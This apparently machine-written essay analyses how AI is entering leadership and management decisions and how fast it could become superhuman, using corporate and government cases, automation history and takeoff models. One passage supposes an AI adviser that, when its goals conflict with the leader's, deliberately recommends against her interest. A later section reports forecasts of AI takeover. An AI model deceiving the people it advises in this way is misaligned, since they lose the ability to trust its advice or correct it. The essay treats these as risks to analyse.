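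Thirty-two advisers may also provide less of a check on one another than 32 people would. Suppose that three of them examine a budget and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If they run on the same model and share all its blind spots, the figure is 10%, a hundred times as high. They also draw on what WAM calls an approved set of inputs and sources, so the officials who approve that set have considerable influence over the advice.

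A United Arab Emirates plan from April 2026 aims to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). The cabinet's own AI adviser was in place long before that deadline. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy that followed in November includes training for 80,000 federal employees, which suggests the government expects to keep many of its staff, even where agents do much of the routine work. The Emirates is a poor guide to what parliaments elsewhere will accept, because it is wealthy and its government is unusually centralised, but its example shows that installing an adviser for a whole cabinet can take much less time than reorganising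 the offices below it.

### Leaders who use chatbots

Other leaders consult chatbots directly. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done in a similar situation, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected, and his spokesperson replied that he did not enter sensitive information.

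Kristersson was consulting AI, the lowest of the five degrees. Still, asking for a second opinion matters more than asking for a fact, because the leader already has a view and is inviting the chatbot to change it. Kristersson did not name a decision on which a chatbot had changed his view.

Records of leaders using AI are rarer than leaders' admissions that they use it. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. He had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question bears directly on a minister's policy. The records include the chatbot's answer, but they can't show whether Kyle would have reached the same view by asking his officials.

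### Companies with an AI director

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. SKAI's vote counts like a human director's, but the human directors can outvote it.

A single vote rarely decides anything. Take a board of nine on which AI has one vote, and suppose that each of the eight people supports a typical proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. AI's vote matters only if they split four to four, which happens with probability

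70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.5%,

where 70 is the number of ways to choose the four supporters. AI would decide about one proposal in 200. Directors discuss proposals with one another, so real votes are even more lopsided than this. If SKAI matters, it will be because directors read its analysis before they vote, and for that it doesn't need a vote.

In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more modest role than SKAI's. Aiden Insight observes board meetings but has no vote. It could easily have more influence on decisions than SKAI if IHC's directors trust it more, but outsiders can't compare the two.

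Two older appointments look like publicity. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named an AI system called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. The rum maker Dictador gave Mika, a humanoid robot, a similar title that year. Software of that period could not have run a company in any serious sense, and people still made the major decisions at Dictador. The titles brought both companies worldwide press coverage at very little cost.

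The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was building an AI agent to help with his own work. The agent finds answers that he would otherwise have to get through several layers of staff. It has no formal title, but it may be more important than the AI systems that do. Zuckerberg makes the decisions, so this is consultation.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a chief executive who can learn about any project within minutes by asking an AI agent has less need to rubber-stamp what his divisions propose, so real authority moves from his managers to him. It also suggests that if he can't check the agent's answers, some of that authority moves to the agent instead. The managers he no longer asks might also have told him something he had not thought to ask about.

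The most ambitious stated goal comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in a 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive. He has also raised the idea of staying on as the company's public face. He would then meet presidents and answer to journalists while AI chose the strategy, leaving him with formal authority and AI with almost all the real authority.

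His remark describes an ambition, not how OpenAI works now, and he benefits from saying such things because he sells AI. Still, at least one chief executive says he would welcome giving up decisions, provided that he could keep part of the role. If others feel the same, chief executives' reluctance may be a smaller obstacle than people usually assume.

### Research inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories are a good place to look for early signs of AI taking part in top decisions, because they have the newest models and staff who know how to use them. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The figure is Anthropic's own assessment, and it used its own models to rate who was leading.

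Leading a research project is also different from leading a laboratory. An AI system could count as leading a project if it plans a series of experiments, runs them and decides which result to follow up. But someone else decides whether the laboratory studies the question, how much computing power the project may use and whether the resulting model is safe to release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that "people still set our research priorities". Most of the work AI leads at these companies is therefore at the level of a senior researcher or team leader.

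The executives' choices depend on that work. If AI runs the experiments that show which of two training methods is better, a director who picks the better one is choosing among options that AI has prepared. AI now leads about a quarter of the research at one laboratory, so executives there must regularly face such choices, even if they read every report carefully.

### Software that manages people

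Below the top roles, AI and simpler software took over some managers' decisions years ago, while people kept doing the work those managers supervised. Uber's software offers trips to human drivers, sets fares, collects passengers' ratings and flags drivers for removal from the platform. A taxi company would employ dispatchers and supervisors for much of this.

Amazon used a similar system in its warehouses. Documents that *The Verge* published in 2019 describe software that tracked how fast each person worked and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, without input from a supervisor. Amazon said supervisors could override it. Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year. This is the fourth degree of involvement, and the software clearly affected decisions.

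The human veto can be weak in practice. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The staff had the formal authority to keep a driver but seem to have used it very little.

Such software is now common, at least in its milder forms. The OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). It found that 90% of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that only records working hours.

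These cases show that supervision can be automated before the work supervised, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Assigning a trip is a calculation, while driving through a city took engineers decades to automate. But a trip assignment also has a result within minutes, unlike most of a chief executive's large decisions. The dispatchers and shift supervisors whom the software replaces also hold ordinary jobs, so replacing them brings the jobs milestone closer.

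Power matters as well, because executives imposed the software on supervisors and workers who could do little to refuse it. Only a board or an owner could impose it on a chief executive.

### The cases side by side

| Case | AI's part | Who can overrule it | Decision known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Consulted, at most | Rama and officials | None |
| Cabinet AI Advisor, Emirates | Recommends; how often ministers follow is unknown | Ministers | None |
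| Kristersson's chatbots | Consulted | Kristersson | None |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna | One vote on the board | The other directors | None |
| Aiden Insight, IHC | Consulted | The board | None |
| Zuckerberg's agent | Consulted | Zuckerberg | None |
| Claude in Anthropic's research | Leads part of the work below the top | Supervising staff | Research choices, by Anthropic's account |
| Warehouse and platform software | Decides subject to a veto, below the top | Company staff | Dismissals |

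AI or other software is known to have shaped decisions in only the last two rows of the table, and neither row concerns a top decision role. The Emirates' adviser is the only official system in the table that could lead a whole government to routinely follow AI's recommendations.

### How far executives follow AI

Surveys suggest that executives are more willing to rely on AI in their decisions than the public cases indicate. In 2025, the software company SAP published a survey of 300 senior executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 44% said they would let AI advice override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf.

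The 44% figure comes close to the right test because it concerns cases where the executive and AI disagree. But it measures what executives say they would do, perhaps only once in their careers, and "normally" following AI is a far stronger condition. SAP also sells AI to such companies, so it benefits if they believe their rivals trust AI. The survey is decent evidence that many executives don't rule out being overruled by AI, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

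In an experiment described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half with ChatGPT, and everyone made a second prediction. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and their predictions turned out worse than those of the group that talked to colleagues.

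A short conversation with AI therefore made executives' judgement worse. One share price over one month is weak evidence about the quality of AI's advice, particularly as current models are much stronger. The change in confidence is more interesting, because leaders will like an adviser who makes them surer of themselves, whether or not the advice is good. Leaders could therefore reach the milestone by replacing human advisers with AI that gives worse advice.

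### Why private use is hard to count

The public cases are a biased sample. A company that gives an AI a senior title usually wants publicity, but a minister who asks a chatbot about a tax reform has little to gain by admitting it. Kristersson was criticised after he said he used AI, which has probably made other leaders less willing to disclose their own use. They may also worry about revealing confidential material, or about a court or journalist demanding the records.

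As a result, we can infer very little about the number of users from the number of known cases. Suppose that three heads of government are known to take advice from chatbots. The true number is six if half of all cases become known, but sixty if only one in twenty does. Sixty would be nearly a third of the leaders of the United Nations' 193 member states.

Leaders' staff are harder still to count. Say ten officials each write part of a briefing, and each has a 20% chance of having used AI for the substance of her part. The chance that AI contributed to at least one part is

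1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The head of government who reads it may believe, quite sincerely, that she makes her decisions without AI.

Requests like *New Scientist*'s can uncover some of this, but only in countries with strong disclosure laws, and usually not when an official uses a private account.

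## What slows AI at the top and what slows it in ordinary jobs

Private use of AI can spread quickly among leaders because they need nobody's permission. Giving AI a leader's post or a clerk's whole job takes longer because laws, habits and the way organisations work all delay adoption. At the top, most of these barriers keep a person in the post but don't stop that person from following an AI's advice. In ordinary jobs, a rule that keeps a person in the post also prevents the job from being automated.

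### Laws that reserve top offices for people

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's company law affects businesses across the country. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every board member to be "a natural person", which means a human being. Section 142, which covers officers such as chief executives, has no such requirement, although its wording implies that officers can sign documents, resign and die. A Delaware board could probably let software do most of a chief executive's work, but it is unclear whether the software could legally hold the post.

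Section 141(e) matters more for the leadership milestone. It protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a legal person. A director who relies directly on a chatbot's advice may therefore lack this protection, but one who relies on a report that the finance chief wrote with AI's help probably has it. This gives boards a reason to get AI's advice through a human intermediary, but little reason to ignore it.

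British law is looser. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs at least one human director, and its other directors can be legal persons, such as other companies. AI is not a legal person and can't be a director, but a company that relies on AI for its decisions could be one. A 2015 act would ban most corporate directors, but the ban had not taken effect when the law firm Burness Paull wrote its undated guide, *Appointing and resigning company directors a how to guide*.

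Some American legislators want to rule out AI officers as well. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company and would void any such appointment. Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to be able to blame a human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains a similar ban.

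The Ohio bill would still let a chief executive follow AI's recommendations every day. It would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for any harm that a recommendation causes, which implies that people will use them.

Constitutions protect public offices even more firmly. An American president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years. Changing these requirements would normally take a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. But no constitution limits how often a president may follow an adviser's recommendations, including an AI's.

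### Liability, distrust and self-interest

Courts and voters want someone to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong. Since January 1, 2026, people in California who develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A chief executive who has to answer for AI's mistakes has good reason to check its work, and she may find that it is wrong. The demand for a responsible person therefore slows the transfer of real authority to AI as well as formal authority.

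It could also weaken with time. A chief executive already answers for decisions she bases on bad human advice. If AI builds a better record than consultants, shareholders may start to ask why she ignored its advice.

Public distrust of the kind Kristersson faced mainly hinders uses of AI that the public can see. It is a much stronger barrier to an AI candidate for prime minister than to an AI adviser voters never hear about.

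Leaders also have unusual control over whether AI replaces them. A clerk's employer decides whether software takes over the clerk's job, but a prime minister decides for herself how much to rely on AI. She may refuse to rely on it out of pride, or because she likes making decisions.

Refusals by today's leaders would delay the leadership milestone but not necessarily for long, because leaders leave. Suppose that they stay for six years on average, that posts change hands at a steady rate, and that every present leader refuses to follow AI while three quarters of their successors normally follow it. After t years the share of posts whose holders follow AI is

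0.75 × (1 − e^(−t/6)),

which reaches half after 6 × ln 3 ≈ 6.6 years. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the successors. If only half of them follow AI, the share never quite gets to 50%.

### Rules that protect workers

In ordinary jobs the biggest barrier is physical work, which software can't do without capable robots. Contracts add a shorter delay. A union agreement may fix the number of people on each shift until it expires, and a company that pays an outside call centre may have years left on its contract. Unions can also lobby for new laws, as they did in California.

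Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, employers in the state may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If they rely primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer has to tell the worker in writing. The act doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it.

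The act makes it harder for employers to let software fire workers, but no harder to replace workers with software. An insurer can still hand its claims to AI and dismiss the clerks who processed them, as long as a human manager makes that decision. The act most directly protects supervisors' jobs, since someone has to check the software's decisions. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) notes that gig workers lost their protection before the bill passed, so app-based drivers who work as independent contractors would probably get no help from the act.

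A companion law deals with replacement more directly. From January 1, 2027, California employers giving notice of a mass layoff caused wholly or substantially by automation must list the occupations affected and the work the technology will do, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law doesn't forbid such layoffs. It may be most useful as a source of evidence, because the state will publish summaries of the notices, and they should be more reliable than what chief executives tell investors about AI.

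Licensing can keep people in their jobs even when AI does the work better. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI may still advise. If a pharmacist in such a clinic follows AI's advice on every prescription, her job isn't automated because the clinic still needs her, whereas a chief executive who follows AI just as faithfully counts towards the leadership milestone.

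Even so, a licence protects a profession better than it protects each job in it. If AI does most of the work, one pharmacist may be able to approve as many prescriptions as five used to, and the clinic can lay off the other four without breaking the law.

### The telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, when operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and did not replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why replacing operators took AT&T so long.

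A lack of money or knowledge can't explain why AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching. The company was enormous, made its own equipment and had tested automatic switching since the early 1900s. When it began recommending the technology for large cities in 1917, its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators there.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that one obstacle to replacing telephone operators was that their work was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Besides connecting calls, operators helped callers who didn't know a number, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Dial service needed new handsets, new directories and sometimes new buildings. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T thought of putting letters next to the numbers. Then the company had to teach the public to use the dial.

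The economists use a simple model to show how such ties can make a sensible company keep an outdated job. Each of the company's activities requires a task of its own and one shared task, such as connecting calls. Let s be the saving from automating both tasks, half from each, and m the saving from doing both in the same way, whether by hand or by machine. The cost of each activity is then

- 1 − m if people do both tasks,
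- 1 − s/2 if machines do only the shared task,
- 1 − s − m if machines do both.

With s = 0.3 and m = 0.2, replacing only the operators would raise the company's costs from 0.80 to 0.85. Automating everything would cut them by more than a third, to 0.50, but AT&T would have to pay for new equipment in every activity. A company in this position may go years without changing anything and then change a great deal at once.

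The other obstacle was market size. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators struggled with this complexity in large cities, so machines were most valuable there, and small-town exchanges gained much less from them.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
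| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

The delay also occurred outside AT&T and its regulated monopoly. State postal organisations ran the telephones in Britain, where automation lasted from 1912 to 1976, and in Australia, where it lasted from 1912 to 1991.

In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan uses the telephone exchange to argue that inertia will slow AI too. He says the last American operator was replaced in the 1980s, a little after AT&T's manual exchanges ended. The comparison is useful, but the full period of almost 90 years is a poor estimate of the adoption lag for the jobs milestone, which requires automating only half of jobs. Dial covered 32% of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Linear interpolation between those figures puts 50% coverage in about 1936, only 17 years after the Norfolk installation.

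Telephone operators' jobs disappeared more slowly than manual exchanges did. In smaller cities, the switch to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half, and those who remained handled long-distance calls and enquiries. The growing network also created work for operators elsewhere. Most of the jobs eventually disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. Younger women were just as likely to have jobs as before, because other clerical and service work grew.

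AI should be easier to fit into an office than dial telephones were to fit into the telephone network, because an AI agent can often use the same email, forms and software as the clerk it replaces, and customers don't need new equipment. But an employer may not discover how many other people relied on a clerk until after she has left.

### How a leader hands over real authority

AT&T had to rebuild much of its business before it could use automatic telephone switches, but a leader can get AI's advice just by asking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority then shifts to the AI on any issue it understands and the leader does not.

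The model also shows that a good adviser gives a leader a reason to learn less. She does best where a little more study would cost exactly as much as it gained her:

g′(E) = B × (1 − αe).

E is again the share of issues she masters, g(E) is the cost of mastering them, and B is her gain from each. The right-hand side gets smaller as the adviser becomes better informed (a higher e) or more closely aligned with her (a higher α), so she studies less. Suppose α is 0.8 and g(E) = B × E², which means she would master half of all issues without an adviser. With a human adviser who has an answer 60% of the time, she masters 26% of issues, and his proposals go through on 44%. With an AI that has an answer 95% of the time, she masters 12%, and its proposals go through on 84%.

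Nobody has forced her to give up power. She stopped studying questions that AI can answer because she found better uses for her time, and the Delaware, Ohio and constitutional rules would not prevent this. She could regain her authority by studying the issues again, but that becomes harder once she has lost the habit and her human experts have left.

### When the leader and AI disagree

The case for deferring to AI depends on how accurate each of them is. Take a series of yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer, and assume that the leader's errors are independent of AI's. If the leader is right 60% of the time and AI 75%, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in

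0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.15 + 0.30 = 45%

of decisions. AI is right in 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds, of these disagreements. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy, with the leader still at 60%, gives the following results.

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | How often AI is then right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 50% |
| 75% | 45% | 67% |
| 85% | 43% | 79% |
| 95% | 41% | 93% |

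When an AI is only modestly more accurate than a leader, there is still plenty of room to argue about whether she should defer to it. If she overrules an AI that is right 75% of the time, she will still be right one time in three, so she could hold out for years and feel vindicated fairly often. If the AI is right 95% of the time, overruling it is a mistake about 13 times out of 14, and she would look foolish if anyone kept track of the results.

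She would find it hard to tell whether the AI's judgement was better than hers. After only nine disagreements, there is an 86% chance that the AI with 75% accuracy has been right more often than she has, but the results of nine major policies might take a decade to arrive and would still be open to dispute. In practice, she would have to judge AI by its arguments or by its record on quicker questions, such as public forecasts, and neither is a sure guide to its strategic judgement.

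### Cheap advice and competitive pressure

AI advice is also much easier for a company to adopt than automation. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish point solutions, which fit into existing work, from system solutions, which require a new system around them. An AI adviser is mostly a point solution, because a chief executive can read its memo as she reads anyone else's without changing how the rest of the company works.

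Suppose the adviser costs $100,000 a year, including secure access to the company's records. A company with an annual profit of $500 million recovers the cost if better decisions raise its profit by 0.02%. An AI system that takes over a clerk's job can save little more than one clerk's pay, and the company also has to rearrange the work around it. The adviser becomes more expensive if its makers have to connect it to dozens of old databases, but they would only have to do this once for the whole board.

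Competition adds to the pressure on leaders to take advice from AI. If a company's rivals use AI to choose better prices and acquisitions, the company will fall behind until its chief executive takes similar advice or its owners replace her with someone who does. Governments negotiating over trade or security face a similar incentive, because neither side will want to have the worse adviser.

This pressure may be weaker than it sounds. Rajan points out that established companies have an advantage over challengers without the latest technology, because their processes assure customers of reliable service. A badly advised company may also discover its mistake too late to copy its rivals. Governments face less pressure than companies, since a country with poor economic policies rarely ceases to exist and voters judge leaders on more than the economy. Competition also pushes companies to replace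 clerks, so it speeds up both milestones. It helps AI reach top roles first only because a leader can change her adviser faster than a company can reorganise its offices.

### Reasons to overrule a more accurate adviser

The disagreement calculation assumes that the leader and AI make independent errors, but both might rely on the same official statistics or the same fashionable economic theory. This does not weaken the case for following AI when they disagree. In the extreme case, where AI is right whenever the leader is, they disagree on only 15% of decisions, and AI is right on all of them. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. When they agree, they are right 82% of the time if their errors are independent and only 71% of the time in the extreme case. A leader reassured by AI's agreement should therefore be less confident than she is. If many leaders use the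 same AI, they may also all make the same mistake at once.

Different goals are a bigger problem. Suppose that AI judges 95% of decisions correctly, but that on one decision in five its goals conflict with the leader's and it recommends the opposite of what it thinks would serve her. Its advice is then good for her

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

of the time. That is still better than her own 60%, so she would gain on average by following it. But the bad advice would be concentrated on the issues where AI, or whoever controls it, has something to gain. She might never find the pattern, because on most issues the adviser would be excellent.

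Leaders may also know when to trust themselves. A prime minister who has spent twenty years in her party may know better than any AI which of its members will vote against her. Suppose that she is right 95% of the time on the fifth of decisions she knows best and about 51% of the time on the rest, which averages 60%. If she decides that fifth herself and follows the 75% AI on everything else, she will be right

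0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 79%

of the time, which is better than either could do alone. This is a good argument for keeping human judgement, but not much of an argument against the leadership milestone, because she would still be following AI on four decisions in five. She also has to know which decisions belong to her fifth. Overconfident leaders will think it is much larger.

Finally, many political decisions don't have the kind of right answer that the calculation requires. A finance minister considering a higher fuel tax can ask AI how much it would cost rural drivers and how much cleaner city air would be. Even accurate answers wouldn't settle how much a rural driver's money should count against a city child's health. Elections exist partly to settle whose interests count for how much, and a minister who loses one has not necessarily made a factual mistake. The accuracy argument is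 therefore stronger for a chief executive whose company's owners mainly want profit than for a head of government. If the minister asks for a recommendation anyway, the AI system has to give some weight to each group, and she adopts those weights as policy if she follows the recommendation without examining them.

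## How quickly human-level AI could become superhuman

The faster AI goes from human-level to superhuman, the sooner its advice will change from something a leader can reasonably dispute to something she would look foolish rejecting. Well-informed people disagree about whether this transition will take months or decades, mainly because they disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research.

### How AI speeds up AI research

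A few years ago, staff at Anthropic used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. By 2025–2026, agents were writing and editing code on their own, sometimes entire files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As AI improves, it can do more of the research that improves it further.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It concentrates on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. If AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's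 computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems get harder. Economists describe this with a simple formula. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, R the amount of research effort and g the rate at which A grows:

g = R^λ / A^β.

Here λ stands for how much extra effort helps and β for how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in step with A, and the formula becomes

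g = A^(λ − β).

Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and gradually slows down if r is less than 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, within about a year and a half of full automation AI would be improving ten times as fast as it does now, making a year's progress at today's pace in five weeks.

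These estimates rest on little data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. At that value, progress would continue at the same pace. The case for an explosion therefore depends on a difference of a few tenths in a number that nobody can yet measure well.

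### What could damp the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that way. More data centres would provide more computing power, but local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

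Time is another limit, since training a leading model can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI's abilities can't shoot up without limit in a finite time unless the time for one trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes three months, AI is 16 times as capable after a year, which is very fast but still finite. The explosion happens only if each generation also takes, say, half as long as the one before, because then

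3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

is enough for any number of generations. Companies can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training run, but it is unclear how far this can go.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people needed as long as before for the other 10%, research could never go more than ten times as fast. If AI couldn't do the last 1%, which is Karnofsky's worry, research could still go up to a hundred times as fast. Similarly, if two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one part's use to almost nothing, the total only halves. Because of such limits, Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, each stalling until AI can help with the remaining part.

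The remaining problems may also be much harder than the ones AI has solved. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the ones within easy reach. An experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI works on its own, is consistent with this. It used a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where 82 improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. By METR's very uncertain estimate, speeding up training by a further 1% takes people about 16 hours and costs $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for a speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reports that six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions.

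### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could now keep speeding up its own progress without more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- the return to research, r, which they set at 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, x;
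- the points on the index gained when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (x > 1/6.5).

So far it seems to have added less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out at

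4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. The staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower still.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. Suppose AI doubled staff productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The recent gain would then be 19% per point (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the paper's calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

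The loop could also pass the threshold without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. If the number is 0.6, an improvement worth 10% leads to further ones worth 6%, 3.6% and so on, and the effect dies out. If it is 1.1, the next improvements are worth 11% and 12.1%. Over a few rounds, that is hard to distinguish from ordinary good progress. Fast progress also doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because companies may be spending more on computers.

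### Gradual change or a sudden jump

Takeoff speed is a common name for how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have long disagreed about what will happen to the economy before that happens.

Christiano expects large economic effects well before superhuman AI. He has made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He argues that developers will have slightly worse AI before they have extremely capable AI, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Developers try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to grow fairly smoothly.

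Yudkowsky replies that a system can have nearly all the necessary parts and still produce very little of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they haven't built even a small part of a civilisation. He also expects law and bureaucracy to keep the economic effects of weaker AI small. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is not technical. He therefore thinks growth will stay at about 5% a year until superhuman AI arrives, which he expects to kill everyone.

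Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could appear suddenly in humans even though evolution proceeded gradually. But AI companies measure and reward usefulness directly. Yudkowsky objects that this shows why the two cases might differ but doesn't establish that AI's usefulness will grow smoothly.

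In Christiano's picture, the jobs milestone is much more likely to come first, because employers would have years to reorganise around weaker AI. That order isn't guaranteed. Output could double without most jobs being automated if companies produced far more with their existing staff, and leaders would have the same years to see whether AI's advice works. In Yudkowsky's picture, superhuman AI arrives before employers have automated much. If it then advises leaders, the leadership milestone comes first. If it kills everyone, as he expects, neither milestone is reached in any meaningful sense.

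The evidence so far supports part of each view. AI's abilities have grown fairly steadily, which fits Christiano's argument, but the economic effects remain small. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Gradual change can still be fast. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress is likely very soon and that AI could take over within 6–12 months. He wants companies to pause until they have much better ways to keep AI safe and under control. On that schedule, employers would have very little time to automate ordinary jobs, even if progress were gradual.

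### What the measurements show

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving at longer tasks. They are based mostly on software tasks, and the figures below are for a 50% success rate.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

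In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. (It corrected its method in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.) Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, assume slower growth, with a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours after

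log₂(2,000 / 16) × 4 ≈ 28 months,

in the middle of 2028.

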